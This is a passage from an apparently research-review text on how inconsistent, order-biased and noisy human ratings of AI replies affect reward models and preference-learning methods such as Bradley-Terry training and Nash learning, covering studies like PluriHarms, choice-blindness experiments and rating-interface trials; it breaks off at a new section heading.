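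Some of the 44 cases may be pairs of identical replies that the rater saw at the same time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two answers from the same model, and these could be word for word the same. One case is a reply to a user who had thanked the model for its advice on investing. Another answers the question "Do you want to change the topic?" in a discussion of slavery. People seldom have exactly the same conversation twice, so the rater probably saw both copies of each reply on one screen. The rater's scores would still be inconsistent, but they wouldn't show that a preference had changed over time.

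Four of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues quote include a score of exactly 50, which is another reason for caution. Raters couldn't see the numbers, so they would rarely hit the midpoint by chance. If the slider started in the middle, some of these scores may come from people who never moved it.

### The same request in different words

The three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms give some evidence of wording effects:

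| Subject of the two requests | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Only the reactor pair shows a clear overall shift, of 15 points. One rater gave its two versions 100 and 0. For the app pair, more than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points, but the average barely changed because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. The wording may have raised some people's scores and lowered others', or the scores may have been unstable and would have changed as much with identical wording. PluriHarms can't distinguish these explanations because no rater scored an identical request twice.

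The requests may also not be fully equivalent. One reactor request is for a way to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other is for a way to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater could reasonably find the second goal less alarming. Only one of the app requests includes a statement that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

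They also ran a small survey of 15 people, using reworded items from both datasets. The average scores for two pairs of harm requests shifted by 17.7 points, and one of the two shifts was statistically significant. Two participants (about 13%) changed their score by at least 15 points.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at whether inconsistent raters change the overall verdict on a request. PluriHarms has no repeated items, so they measured consistency indirectly. They grouped the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation expected in random sets of the same rater's scores. A low ratio means that the rater scores requests on one theme more alike than requests in general.

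Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too permissive, and report that removing the inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

Their appendix suggests a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels from the consistent half gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two percentages.

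Removing half of the raters at random would change some verdicts too. Li and colleagues chose borderline requests for PluriHarms, aiming for 64% from the middle three of 11 harm levels. On such requests the majority is often narrow, and replacing a few raters can reverse it. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a comparison with random halves, so it is hard to tell how many of the 17 flips are related to consistency.

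A bigger problem is that the ratio may not measure consistency at all. Requests on the same theme range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful rater should give them very different scores. But a rater who gives every request about children a 95 gets a low ratio and counts as consistent, while one who scores a parent's safety question differently from a predator's gets a higher ratio. The ratio also depends much more on the theme than on the rater. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, themes account for about half of the variation that the other predictors leave unexplained, and raters account for about 11%.

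The upper limit of the scale may explain part of the link with harsher scores. Suppose a lenient rater gives three mild requests on one theme 10, 30 and 50, and three serious requests on another 60, 80 and 100. A harsher rater would score each request 30 points higher, but the scale stops at 100, so the serious requests get 90, 100 and 100. The ratio for the serious theme falls from 0.37 to 0.06, although the harsher rater is no more consistent. The ratio for the mild theme rises to 0.69 because the harsher rater's scores vary less overall. The overall effect therefore depends on how many themes are near the top of the scale. Repeating the analysis with only mid-scale themes would show how much of the correlation remains.

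Other evidence from PluriHarms suggests that raters' answers are far from random. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when given the average scores of all raters instead. Some of this improvement may only reflect a person's habit of scoring high or low, and with an error of almost 20 points, raters' answers could still be quite unstable.

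### Choices that raters didn't notice had changed

Choice blindness means failing to notice that someone has replaced one's stated choice with another. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the one they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a similar test with AI replies. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of the choices, Wu showed raters only the chosen reply on a new page and asked why it was better. For four of the 20 pairs, Wu instead showed the rejected reply, labeled as the rater's choice. Raters pointed out the switch in only 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters missed all four switches.

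This doesn't mean the original choices were arbitrary. To notice a swap, raters had to remember the text they had chosen, with no label or second reply to compare it with. A person can choose a reply for a good reason and then forget its exact content, especially when they have no personal stake in it.

The written explanations suggest that many raters remembered something. In 69 cases, the explanation matched the reply the rater had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In 42 cases, it matched the swapped reply, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. When raters missed the swap but gave a specific reason, the reason fitted their original choice 62% of the time. Language models first sorted the explanations, with manual checks, and Wu recommends having people validate some of the sorting.

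Some raters may also have noticed a swap without saying so. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the rater explicitly said that the reply shown was not the one they had selected. Nine people never said this but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

Testing whether the choices were stable would require showing raters the same pairs again and letting them choose afresh, which Wu leaves for future work. If raters had picked the same reply 90% of the time, their preferences would have been fairly stable, even if they noticed few swaps. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so their preferences may well have been weak. But those labels came from other people, and two people can disagree while each is sure of their own choice.

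The result is evidence against relying on raters' written reasons to check their choices. One rater praised a swapped reply as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors and the rater had just rejected it. The experiment doesn't show that choice blindness puts wrong labels into training data, because in normal rating work the platform stores the original click and nobody swaps the choice. Wu's separate training runs simulate wrong labels by swapping them deliberately.

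Wu also cites earlier studies in which false feedback about people's choices affected what they did next. Swapping the face a person had chosen for another influenced their later choices between faces, and reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. Wu did not test whether the same happens with AI replies, but if it does, raters' belief that they gave an answer could change their later answers, much as the quantum model assumes that actually giving an answer does.

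### Hidden repeats and changes over time

Researchers can measure instability more directly by mixing repeated items into a task without telling the raters. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) did this with two people who labelled uses of antithesis in research papers; one of the labels was "annoying". One person gave the same label both times to 61 of the 80 repeated items (76%), and the other to 67 (84%). Few labels changed to or from "annoying", and neither person showed a statistically significant tendency in either direction.

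One of the two raters also used "annoying" more often in a second batch, labelled on a different day. For papers from 2026, the rate rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches but stayed flat within each one. Random slips wouldn't usually cause a jump like that, but a change in the rater's standard between the two days could. The raters judged research papers, so the percentages may not carry over to AI outputs, but the same study design would work there.

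### What came before an item

*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* reports the clearest order effect in this group of studies. In its 2022 experiment, 240 online workers scored five items one after another, with two workers assigned to each of the 120 possible orders. The two worst items got lower scores the later they appeared. The best item got higher scores when it came later, but this effect was weaker. The paper suggests that workers avoid extreme scores at first in case something better or worse is coming, and spread their scores out once they know the range.

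If raters of AI outputs do the same, a poor reply would score better at the start of a session than at the end. A search for repeated items, like the one in PRISM, would then count the two scores as a contradiction even if the rater's opinion of the reply hadn't changed. Side-by-side comparisons should be less affected, because the rater sees both replies at the same point in the session.

A label can also depend on the item rated just before it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn looked for this effect in three existing datasets in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, and found that some labels moved towards the previous one and others away from it. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a rater who noticed a contrast effect, tending to score a text as less subjective after several highly subjective ones in a row. One rater's impression is weak evidence, but every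 rater in that project saw the texts in a different random order, so effects like this could explain some of their disagreements.

Order can also give raters useful information. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), people rated the emotion in a series of utterances, either in their original order or shuffled. The two groups gave significantly different ratings, and raters agreed more when the utterances were shuffled. Higher agreement doesn't make the shuffled ratings more accurate, because what someone said earlier can be a good clue to how they feel. Similarly, a rater who sees only one reply from the middle of a chatbot conversation may misjudge it.

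### Where a reply appears on the screen

Position can have a strong effect when options are hard to tell apart. Wu describes an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason for their choice.

The evidence on AI replies is more reassuring. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) analysed data in which the two replies appeared in random order, and people chose the second one almost exactly 50% of the time. This rules out a strong overall bias towards one position, like the half-point bias described in the first section. If one reply were truly better by one point, a bias of that size would raise the favoured position's share to about 60%. Opposite biases could still cancel out, for instance if some people favour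 the first reply and others the second.

AI judges did worse on the same data. All three models tested favoured the second reply, and one chose it over 60% of the time. *PRISM-X* (2026) also found much stronger position effects in AI models that simulated human raters than in the human raters. With four replies in random positions, one type of simulated rater ranked the first reply best 44.9% of the time and the last reply best 7.2% of the time.

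### The missing test of the QQ equality

Nobody seems to have tested the QQ equality on human ratings of AI outputs. Kang's audit applied it to answers from language models.

Beck and colleagues' (2022) experiment on tweets, summarised in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), has the closest design to a test on people. Raters judged whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. When both questions were on one screen, they marked 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. The order of the questions also affected the rates, which were 39.3% for hate speech and 33.8% for offensive language in one of the two orders. This is a true question-order effect in labelling, though not in judgments of AI outputs.

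The overall rates of 39.3% and 33.8% don't determine q, because the two answers could differ anywhere from 5.5% to 73.1% of the time. At least 5.5% of judgments must have called a tweet hateful but not offensive, which suggests that some raters took "offensive" to mean a milder category that excludes hate speech.

If the original records link each rater's two answers, researchers could calculate q without collecting new data. Both questions concern the same short text, so raters need no new information between the answers. Because each person labelled many tweets, researchers could estimate the uncertainty in q from differences between raters.

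## What inconsistent comparisons do to a reward model

Some causes of inconsistency in raters' choices are much easier for a reward model to handle than others. A constant bias towards whichever answer appears first is one of the easier ones.

### Averaging over display order

Suppose answer A is truly better than answer B by 1 unit on the Bradley-Terry scale, and whichever answer appears first gains 1 unit. When A comes first, it leads by 2 units and wins 88% of comparisons. When B comes first, the bias cancels A's lead and raters split evenly. If half the raters see each order, A wins 69% of comparisons, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a lead of 0.80 units.

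| Share of raters who see A first | A's share of choices | Estimated lead of A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 58% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 80% | 1.42 |
| 100% | 88% | 2.00 |

When each answer comes first equally often, the better answer wins more than half of the comparisons however strong the bias is, so the ranking doesn't change. A's lead shrinks because the bias adds only 15 points to A's share when A comes first but subtracts 23 when B comes first.

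Larger leads shrink proportionally less. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, balanced comparisons give 0.80 for each of those leads but 1.67 for A over C. No set of scores matches all three figures, because the two smaller leads add up to 1.60, but the mismatch is small.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. Correct ranking is enough when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of several answers. But reinforcement learning weighs the scores against a penalty for drifting from the original model, so shrinking every score by a fifth has the same effect as making the penalty 25% stronger. A developer can correct for this by lowering the penalty.

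If the rating platform records the order, a developer can also estimate the bias directly. The formula converts 88% to a lead of 2 and 50% to a lead of 0. The average of the two leads is A's true lead, 1, and half their difference is the bias, also 1. This method assumes that being first adds the same amount to a response's lead for every pair and every rater.

### When the order changes the opinion

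In the Clinton and Gore poll, about 53% called Clinton honest when his question came first and 59% when it came second. The average is 56%, but a pollster who put Clinton first for 80% of people would get 55%. The example with answers A and B assumed that a true lead existed, and the average distorted it. But if judging Gore changes what people think of Clinton, the 56% describes an even mix of people who have just judged Gore and people who haven't, not an opinion that exists independently of question order. A pollster who wants opinions of Clinton unaffected by the Gore question should use the 53%.

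A rater comparing two AI answers has to read one of them first, so there is no baseline without a reading order. Perhaps reading A first sets a standard that B fails to meet, while reading B first makes A's extra detail seem unnecessary. The 88% and the 50% would then both reflect real preferences, formed in different ways. The labels and the estimated lead of 0.80 would be the same as before. The developer would have to decide which reading order matters, and neither matches the experience of a user who sees only one answer.

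### What one score per answer leaves out

Hidden context is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as an unrecorded display order or differences between raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count, which here ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

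The Borda count can put a less popular answer on top. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. But B's average is higher, at 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores put B 0.3 above A:

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Prediction from the fitted scores |
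| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

More data won't fix these errors. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that training finds the closest approximation to the data that the Bradley-Terry formula allows. That approximation also depends on which pairs the developer collects. If raters compare A with B ten times as often as they compare the other pairs, A comes out 0.3 ahead instead.

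Without C, A would win 60 to 40. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulates a reversal of this kind. With two options, the trained language model almost always produced the majority's favourite, but after the researchers added a third, it switched almost entirely to the other original option. Every rater in the 60–40 example is consistent, and none changes their preference between A and B when C appears. The dependence on irrelevant alternatives comes from fitting one set of scores to raters with different preferences.

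The similarity effect causes a different problem when raters pick one favourite from a longer list. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical list with two near-identical answers of a kind that 60% of people like and one answer of a kind that the other 40% like. Choices split 30%, 30% and 40%, so the standard extension of the formula to lists scores the less popular kind 0.29 higher. With one answer of each kind, it correctly scores the popular kind 0.41 higher.

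Xu and colleagues produced the same reversal with real text. They asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, collecting short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, and chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs containing one answer of each type picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. When each comparison in the training data held three informative answers and one short one, accuracy fell below 50%. This drop is expected, because three informative answers sharing 70% of the choices get about 23% each, while the short one gets 30%.

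Some training methods go wrong even with pairs. Xu and colleagues examine one meant to produce answers in proportion to their popularity. If 60% of people prefer one of two ideas and each can be phrased in 10 ways, the method produces the popular idea 60% of the time. If the less popular idea can instead be phrased in 100 ways, the popular one appears only 13% of the time. This happens because the method preserves the 60–40 odds between each phrasing of one idea and each phrasing of the other, so an idea with more phrasings gets more of the output.

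### Comparing answers without scores

A single score per answer also can't represent circular preferences. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by replacing the scores with a preference model, which takes two answers at once and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first.

When preferences go in a circle, no answer is best, so Munos and colleagues also change the goal of training. They look for a way of answering that no other beats more than half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, and in a game like rock-paper-scissors it is a random mix of the options. During training, the language model writes one answer and an opponent writes another. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current model and its starting point. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the probability that the language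 model's answer wins.

They illustrate the difference with three types of people. The first type always prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B, and each type is indifferent about the other two pairs. When the types are equally common, the combined preferences form a cycle in which B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each two thirds of the time. If the first type is slightly rarer than the others, A gets a slightly higher score than B or C, and a language model trained only to maximise that score will always produce A. If the first type is slightly more common, the model will always produce B. In both cases, the Nash solution gives each answer a probability close to one third.

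Other designs keep some structure. The General Preference Model, from *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), gives each answer several numbers instead of one and compares two answers with a rule whose result changes sign when they are swapped. In the simplest case, each answer is an arrow on a flat surface and beats any answer less than half a turn clockwise from it, so three evenly spaced arrows beat each other in a cycle. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) repeatedly replaces the current answer with a new one, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one.

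These designs don't solve the problem of display order. Munos and colleagues assume that the chance of A beating B and the chance of B beating A add up to 100%. In the example with bias towards the first answer, A wins 88% of the time when shown first and B wins 50% of the time when shown first, which adds up to 138%. The preference model has to store a single figure for the pair, so it averages over the orders just as a reward model does. A developer could also give the model the order, but would then have to choose which order's preference to train on.

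Theorists disagree about how much is lost by using scores. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study groups in which each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula but tastes differ. They calculate the ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to what each training method delivers in the worst case. This ratio depends on β, which measures how strongly people's choices respond to differences in quality. For large β, Nash learning keeps the ratio to about half of β, the best any method can guarantee, whereas for RLHF it can grow exponentially with β or without limit.

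*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the source of the compared answers and the model that training starts from. Without this mismatch, RLHF with capped rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. This suggests that developers with diverse raters may gain more from collecting comparisons of their own model's answers than from abandoning scores. Haghtalab is an author of both this paper and the earlier one.

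It is also unclear how often preferences about AI answers are really cyclic. Checking this directly requires comparisons of A with B, B with C and A with C, but a typical answer appears in only one comparison. A preference model trained on such data can find cycles only by generalising from similar answers, and the cycles it finds may be noise.

### Disagreement between raters and within one rater

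An even split on a pair of answers has at least three possible explanations. All the raters may be wavering, half may firmly prefer each answer, or everyone may think the answers are equally good and pick one only because they have to. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that single anonymous choices can't distinguish these cases, however many the developer collects. Such choices reveal only the average preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise proves that a broad class of statistical methods can't in general recover how much raters differ, even from unlimited data of this kind.

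Asking the same rater twice helps separate indecision from lasting differences between raters. Suppose 70% of choices favour A, so two different raters disagree 42% of the time. If raters also contradict themselves 42% of the time, each has the same 70% chance of choosing A. If they never contradict themselves, all the disagreement comes from lasting differences between them. If they contradict themselves 20% of the time, lasting differences account for the remaining 22 percentage points.

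Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater's two answers are independent apart from the rater's lasting tastes. This assumption fails when raters remember their first answer. If equally undecided raters copy their earlier answer on 60% of repeats, the developer would attribute 25 of the 42 points of disagreement to lasting differences in taste that don't exist.

Letting raters say that neither answer is better reveals hidden ties, but repeats don't. Saravanan and colleagues simulated three situations, which call for averaging out the noise, training separate models for different tastes, and asking a clearer question. Only repeats and a "neither" option together reliably identified all three. The simulations used 512 ordinary labels for each pair plus up to 64 repeats and 64 labels with the extra option, far more than developers collect for most pairs.

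Comparing three answers at once is another way to find groups with different tastes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an argument for collecting three-way or other richer feedback. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair among answers A, B and C. If they are choosing at random, each answer will be the favourite of a third of them. If half rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, nobody will choose B as their favourite. The same kind of list that misled Xu and colleagues' reward model can therefore reveal a division between raters that pairwise comparisons don't show, if the developer doesn't fit a single score to it.

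### What randomly swapped labels do

A rater who clicks the wrong answer or stops paying attention adds noise. To measure the effect of noise, Wu swapped some of the labels in 160,800 comparisons from the dataset used in the choice-blindness experiment, then trained 56 reward models on the comparisons. The random swaps covered 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of pairs, and other models trained on the original labels. The models had 86 million or 2 billion parameters.

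Wu measured the margin, the average difference in score between the chosen reply and the rejected one in a separate test set. Curves fitted to the results suggest that swapping 16% of labels halves the margin in the smaller model and swapping 33% halves it in the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher score, changed much less. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

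Wu warns that routine accuracy checks could miss this damage. However, the 4.5-point loss from swapping 30% of the labels was about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing. Swapping half of the labels, which removes all the information from them, lowered accuracy by only 17.4 points.

The margin shrinks mostly as expected under the Bradley-Terry formula. If a reply wins 95% of comparisons, swapping 16% of the labels reduces that to about 80% and its lead from 3 points to 1.4, which accurately reflects the less reliable labels. With 33% of labels swapped, an exact fit would lose about two thirds of its margin. The larger model lost half, so it can't have fitted the label frequencies exactly.

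Swaps did far more damage when Wu concentrated them on close pairs. In both models, swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly eliminated the overall margin, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. In the smaller model, swapping the close pairs reversed 40% of the model's preferences on the test set, while swapping the clear pairs reversed 23%.

Real raters are also more likely to waver on close pairs, so random swaps may understate the harm from their inconsistency. But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas raters who can't decide would still give the original label about half the time. Ordinary indecision should therefore do less damage than these reversals did.

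Noise may also make a reward model rely more on superficial features. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from .16 with the original labels to .29 with 30% of them swapped.

In a final test, each reward model picked the reply it scored highest from up to 64 candidates for each of 200 requests. Wu judged the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. By that model's scores, this selection gained 0.335 points when the training labels were clean and almost nothing when half were swapped. The models trained on swapped labels still gave their chosen replies higher scores as the number of candidates grew, which Wu describes as an illusion of improvement. Random scores would also rise, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of eight.

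### Models of an unreliable rater

Developers can try to correct for inconsistency by changing their assumption about how a rater's preferences lead to choices. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) prove in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that reward training recovers a rater's underlying preferences if the rater chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule. In a simulation with about 33,000 comparisons, the recovered preferences closely matched the rater's. They also found that a wrong assumption about how raters choose can produce a badly tuned language model.

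A common approach adds a reliability parameter, β, to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

When β is 0, the rater chooses at random, and when β is large, the rater almost always picks the answer with the higher score. β can differ between raters. A rater with β = 1 has a 73% chance of picking the higher-scoring answer when its true lead is 1, and a rater with β = 2 has the same chance when the true lead is 0.5, so a developer can't separate reliability from the size of the lead using anonymous labels. If the platform records who gave each label, and raters judge the same or similar answers, the developer can estimate how reliable each rater is compared with the others.

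Even then, a low β may mean unusual taste instead of carelessness. A rater who flips a coin every time would get a β near zero, but so would a rater with firm opinions that match the majority's on only half of the pairs. Giving both less weight makes sense for the first rater, but it also discounts the second rater's real preferences. Only asking them to judge the same pairs again could tell the two apart.

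Some methods fit a separate reliability value for each comparison. A single label can't determine this value, so the methods have to estimate it from other features of the pair. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits this value while training a language model directly on comparisons, without a reward model. The paper doesn't treat the value as a measure of rater noise, since disagreement can also come from unclear tasks or real differences in taste. It also finds that differences in answer length can change the value when the strength of preference stays the same.

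*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to set β for each label. The language model takes the request, the answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The higher that probability, the closer β is to zero. A rater who avoids the error that the Linda problem invites still gets a high β.

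They tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger set, a language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training on these labels, 1.8% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with β adjusted for each label.

Under the formula, a minority of labels can outweigh the majority if their β is high enough. If three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the correct answer, the correct answer scores higher only if its label has more than three times the β of each biased label. With five biased labels for every correct one, the ratio must exceed five, and the success rate in the experiment fell to 53.5%.

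The extra information comes from the language model, not from the raters. Success rates rose by more than 80 points for the 21 types of bias that the model recognised with over 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four types on which its accuracy was below 55%. Horter and colleagues tuned the method on questions with known correct answers. Matters of taste, such as tone, have no such answers, and the method could replace raters' preferences with the language model's opinions. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism. The method also can't tell from the text alone whether a rater chose an answer because it appeared first.

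Developers can instead ask raters for more than a yes or no. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, convert each rating to a number between 0 and 1. "Better" counts as 1, "same" as 0.5 and "slightly better" as 0.75. If Z is that number, the loss for a comparison is

−Z × log P(A preferred to B) − (1 − Z) × log P(B preferred to A)

This loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss when Z is 0 or 1. A "slightly better" label moves the estimated lead towards 1.1 points, where the formula gives a 75% preference probability, and a tie moves it towards zero.

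Finer labels can make estimates more precise. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. With yes-or-no labels, the variance of each label is 0.16. If 60% of raters choose "better" and 40% choose "same", the average is still 0.8 but the variance is only 0.06, so a developer needs fewer than half as many labels for the same precision. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, finer scales produced more accurate reward models, and so did including some ties.

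The method assumes that the average rating equals the share of people who prefer A. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer A. This makes the number clear, but raters then have to predict other people's opinions, which they may do badly. A single label also can't show how stable a judgment is. A rater who chooses "slightly better" may be certain of it, or might call A much better or worse on another day.

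### Quantum models that learn order effects

None of these methods lets one judgment change the next. *An inductive bias from quantum mechanics* (Gili, Alonso and Schuld, 2023) describes a model that does. The model represents each yes/no question as a quantum measurement with adjustable settings and applies the measurements one after another to the same state. When the question order changes, the measurements change order but keep their settings. Training adjusts the settings until the simulated answers match the data. The researchers simulated the quantum computer on an ordinary one.

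The training data were artificial. Each question in the main dataset asks whether a person is honest, and each person has a likeability score that sets the chance of a yes. The score of the person asked about second moves halfway towards the first person's score. With two questions, stronger order effects in this dataset led the model to learn measurements whose order mattered more (they were further from commuting). A second dataset with much weaker order effects showed no clear trend.

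Gili and colleagues then tested whether the model could predict answers in orders it had not been trained on, using sets of three to five questions, which have between 6 and 120 possible orders. Error on the new orders fell during training but stayed higher than on the training orders, and the researchers call the result weak. They do not claim that the model outperforms classical ones.

A classical rule generated the main dataset, so at least one classical model would fit it perfectly. The quantum model generally can't fit it perfectly, because it uses projections and must satisfy the QQ equality. Under that rule, if two people have likeability scores of .1 and .5, the score of whoever comes second becomes .3. The two answers then differ 34% of the time in one order and 50% in the other, which gives a q of 16 points. The quantum model can learn that order matters but can't reproduce the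 exact pattern.

To train a model like this on raters, a developer would need each rater's answers to several questions about the same reply, with different raters answering in different orders. An ordinary preference dataset has one label per pair and often no record of what the rater judged beforehand. A developer can't detect an order effect from a single label, or use it to test whether a quantum or a classical model explains order effects better.

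## Trials of ways to collect more consistent feedback

Statistical corrections can't recover a display order or an earlier question that nobody recorded. Some researchers have therefore changed the rating task itself.

### Bringing choices into line with a formula

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to choose the way the training algorithm assumes they do. Participants compared routes in a simple driving game, not chatbot replies. The vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned the scoring before comparing routes.

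An algorithm can assume that people judge a route in one of two main ways. The more common assumption is that they judge it by partial return, which is the total points scored on the route. The other is that they judge it by regret, which measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. A vehicle that collects coins while driving away from the goal can do well on partial return and badly on regret.

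| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showed each route's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changed the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

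The last change, rewording the question, was the easiest to make. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret). In another version of the game, where tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, neither of the two reworded questions significantly shifted choices towards the measure it was meant to target. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to target a third measure but significantly shifted choices towards regret.

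Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired participants. That group reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return. The untrained group's choices were also fairly close to regret already, which left less room for improvement.

The significance tests compare individual choices, and each person made dozens of them. In the experiments with nine or ten people per group, a few unusual participants could have produced some of the differences, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. The first experiment, with about 40 people per group, is the most reliable, but a developer can't copy it because showing raters the formula's result requires already knowing the scores that the ratings are supposed to measure.

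### Better measurement or a taught answer?

People will agree more with a formula after learning to apply it. Greater agreement improves measurement only if the new data more accurately reflect what people value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check this because they had taught every participant the true scoring. They trained reward functions on the participants' choices and tested how often a vehicle guided by these functions drove almost perfectly.

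In most of the experiments it did so more often, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged this from graphs, not with a statistical test. But agreement with the formula and accuracy did not always rise together. People taught to calculate partial return followed it more closely than the control group, yet their choices produced worse reward functions. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of partial return, which can leave the true scoring undetermined. People who learned regret in one game and chose in another followed the formula no more closely than the control group, but their choices produced better reward functions.

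Nobody can run the same check on chatbot replies, because there is no known scoring to recover. If a developer tells raters to prefer the shorter of two correct replies, the raters will agree with one another more often and the reward model will predict their choices better, even if users would rather have the longer reply.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes InstructGPT's raters as an extension of its designers. The researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a chat room, and tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Teaching raters the expected answer is the purpose of training when a company wants its own judgment applied at scale, but when it wants to find out what users like, the same training partly replaces the opinions it is trying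 to measure.

The driving experiments also have limited relevance to ordinary comparisons of two replies. Partial return and regret differ when someone judges a sequence of decisions, so the choice between them matters more for AI agents that carry out long tasks. None of the interventions dealt with order effects.

### More information for raters

Raters may also be inconsistent because they don't know enough to judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares three labelling setups, with the same raters labelling a different set of pairs in each. When they saw only the conversation and two replies, their labels raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines and a description of the task increased the gain to 1.1 points, and also giving them search engines and leading AI models increased it to 3.2.

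Looking things up probably helped with factual questions, but part of the largest gain may have come from raters adopting the AI models' opinions, which would make the labels less of an independent human check. The scores also measure how useful the labels were for training, not whether the raters would give the same labels again.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) tries to limit the AI's influence on raters. Raters state a preference and explain it before they see an AI-written comparison of the two replies, and they may then revise their answers. If the platform stores both versions, a developer can measure how much the comparison changed them. But the experiment with Polish judges and lawyers suggests that stating a first judgment can itself affect the final one.

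The PrivacyAlign screen also warns raters when their answers contradict each other. This catches careless mistakes, but a rater can clear the warning by changing either answer, without forming a firmer opinion. The warnings would also hide order effects in the collected data.

### Paying for careful work

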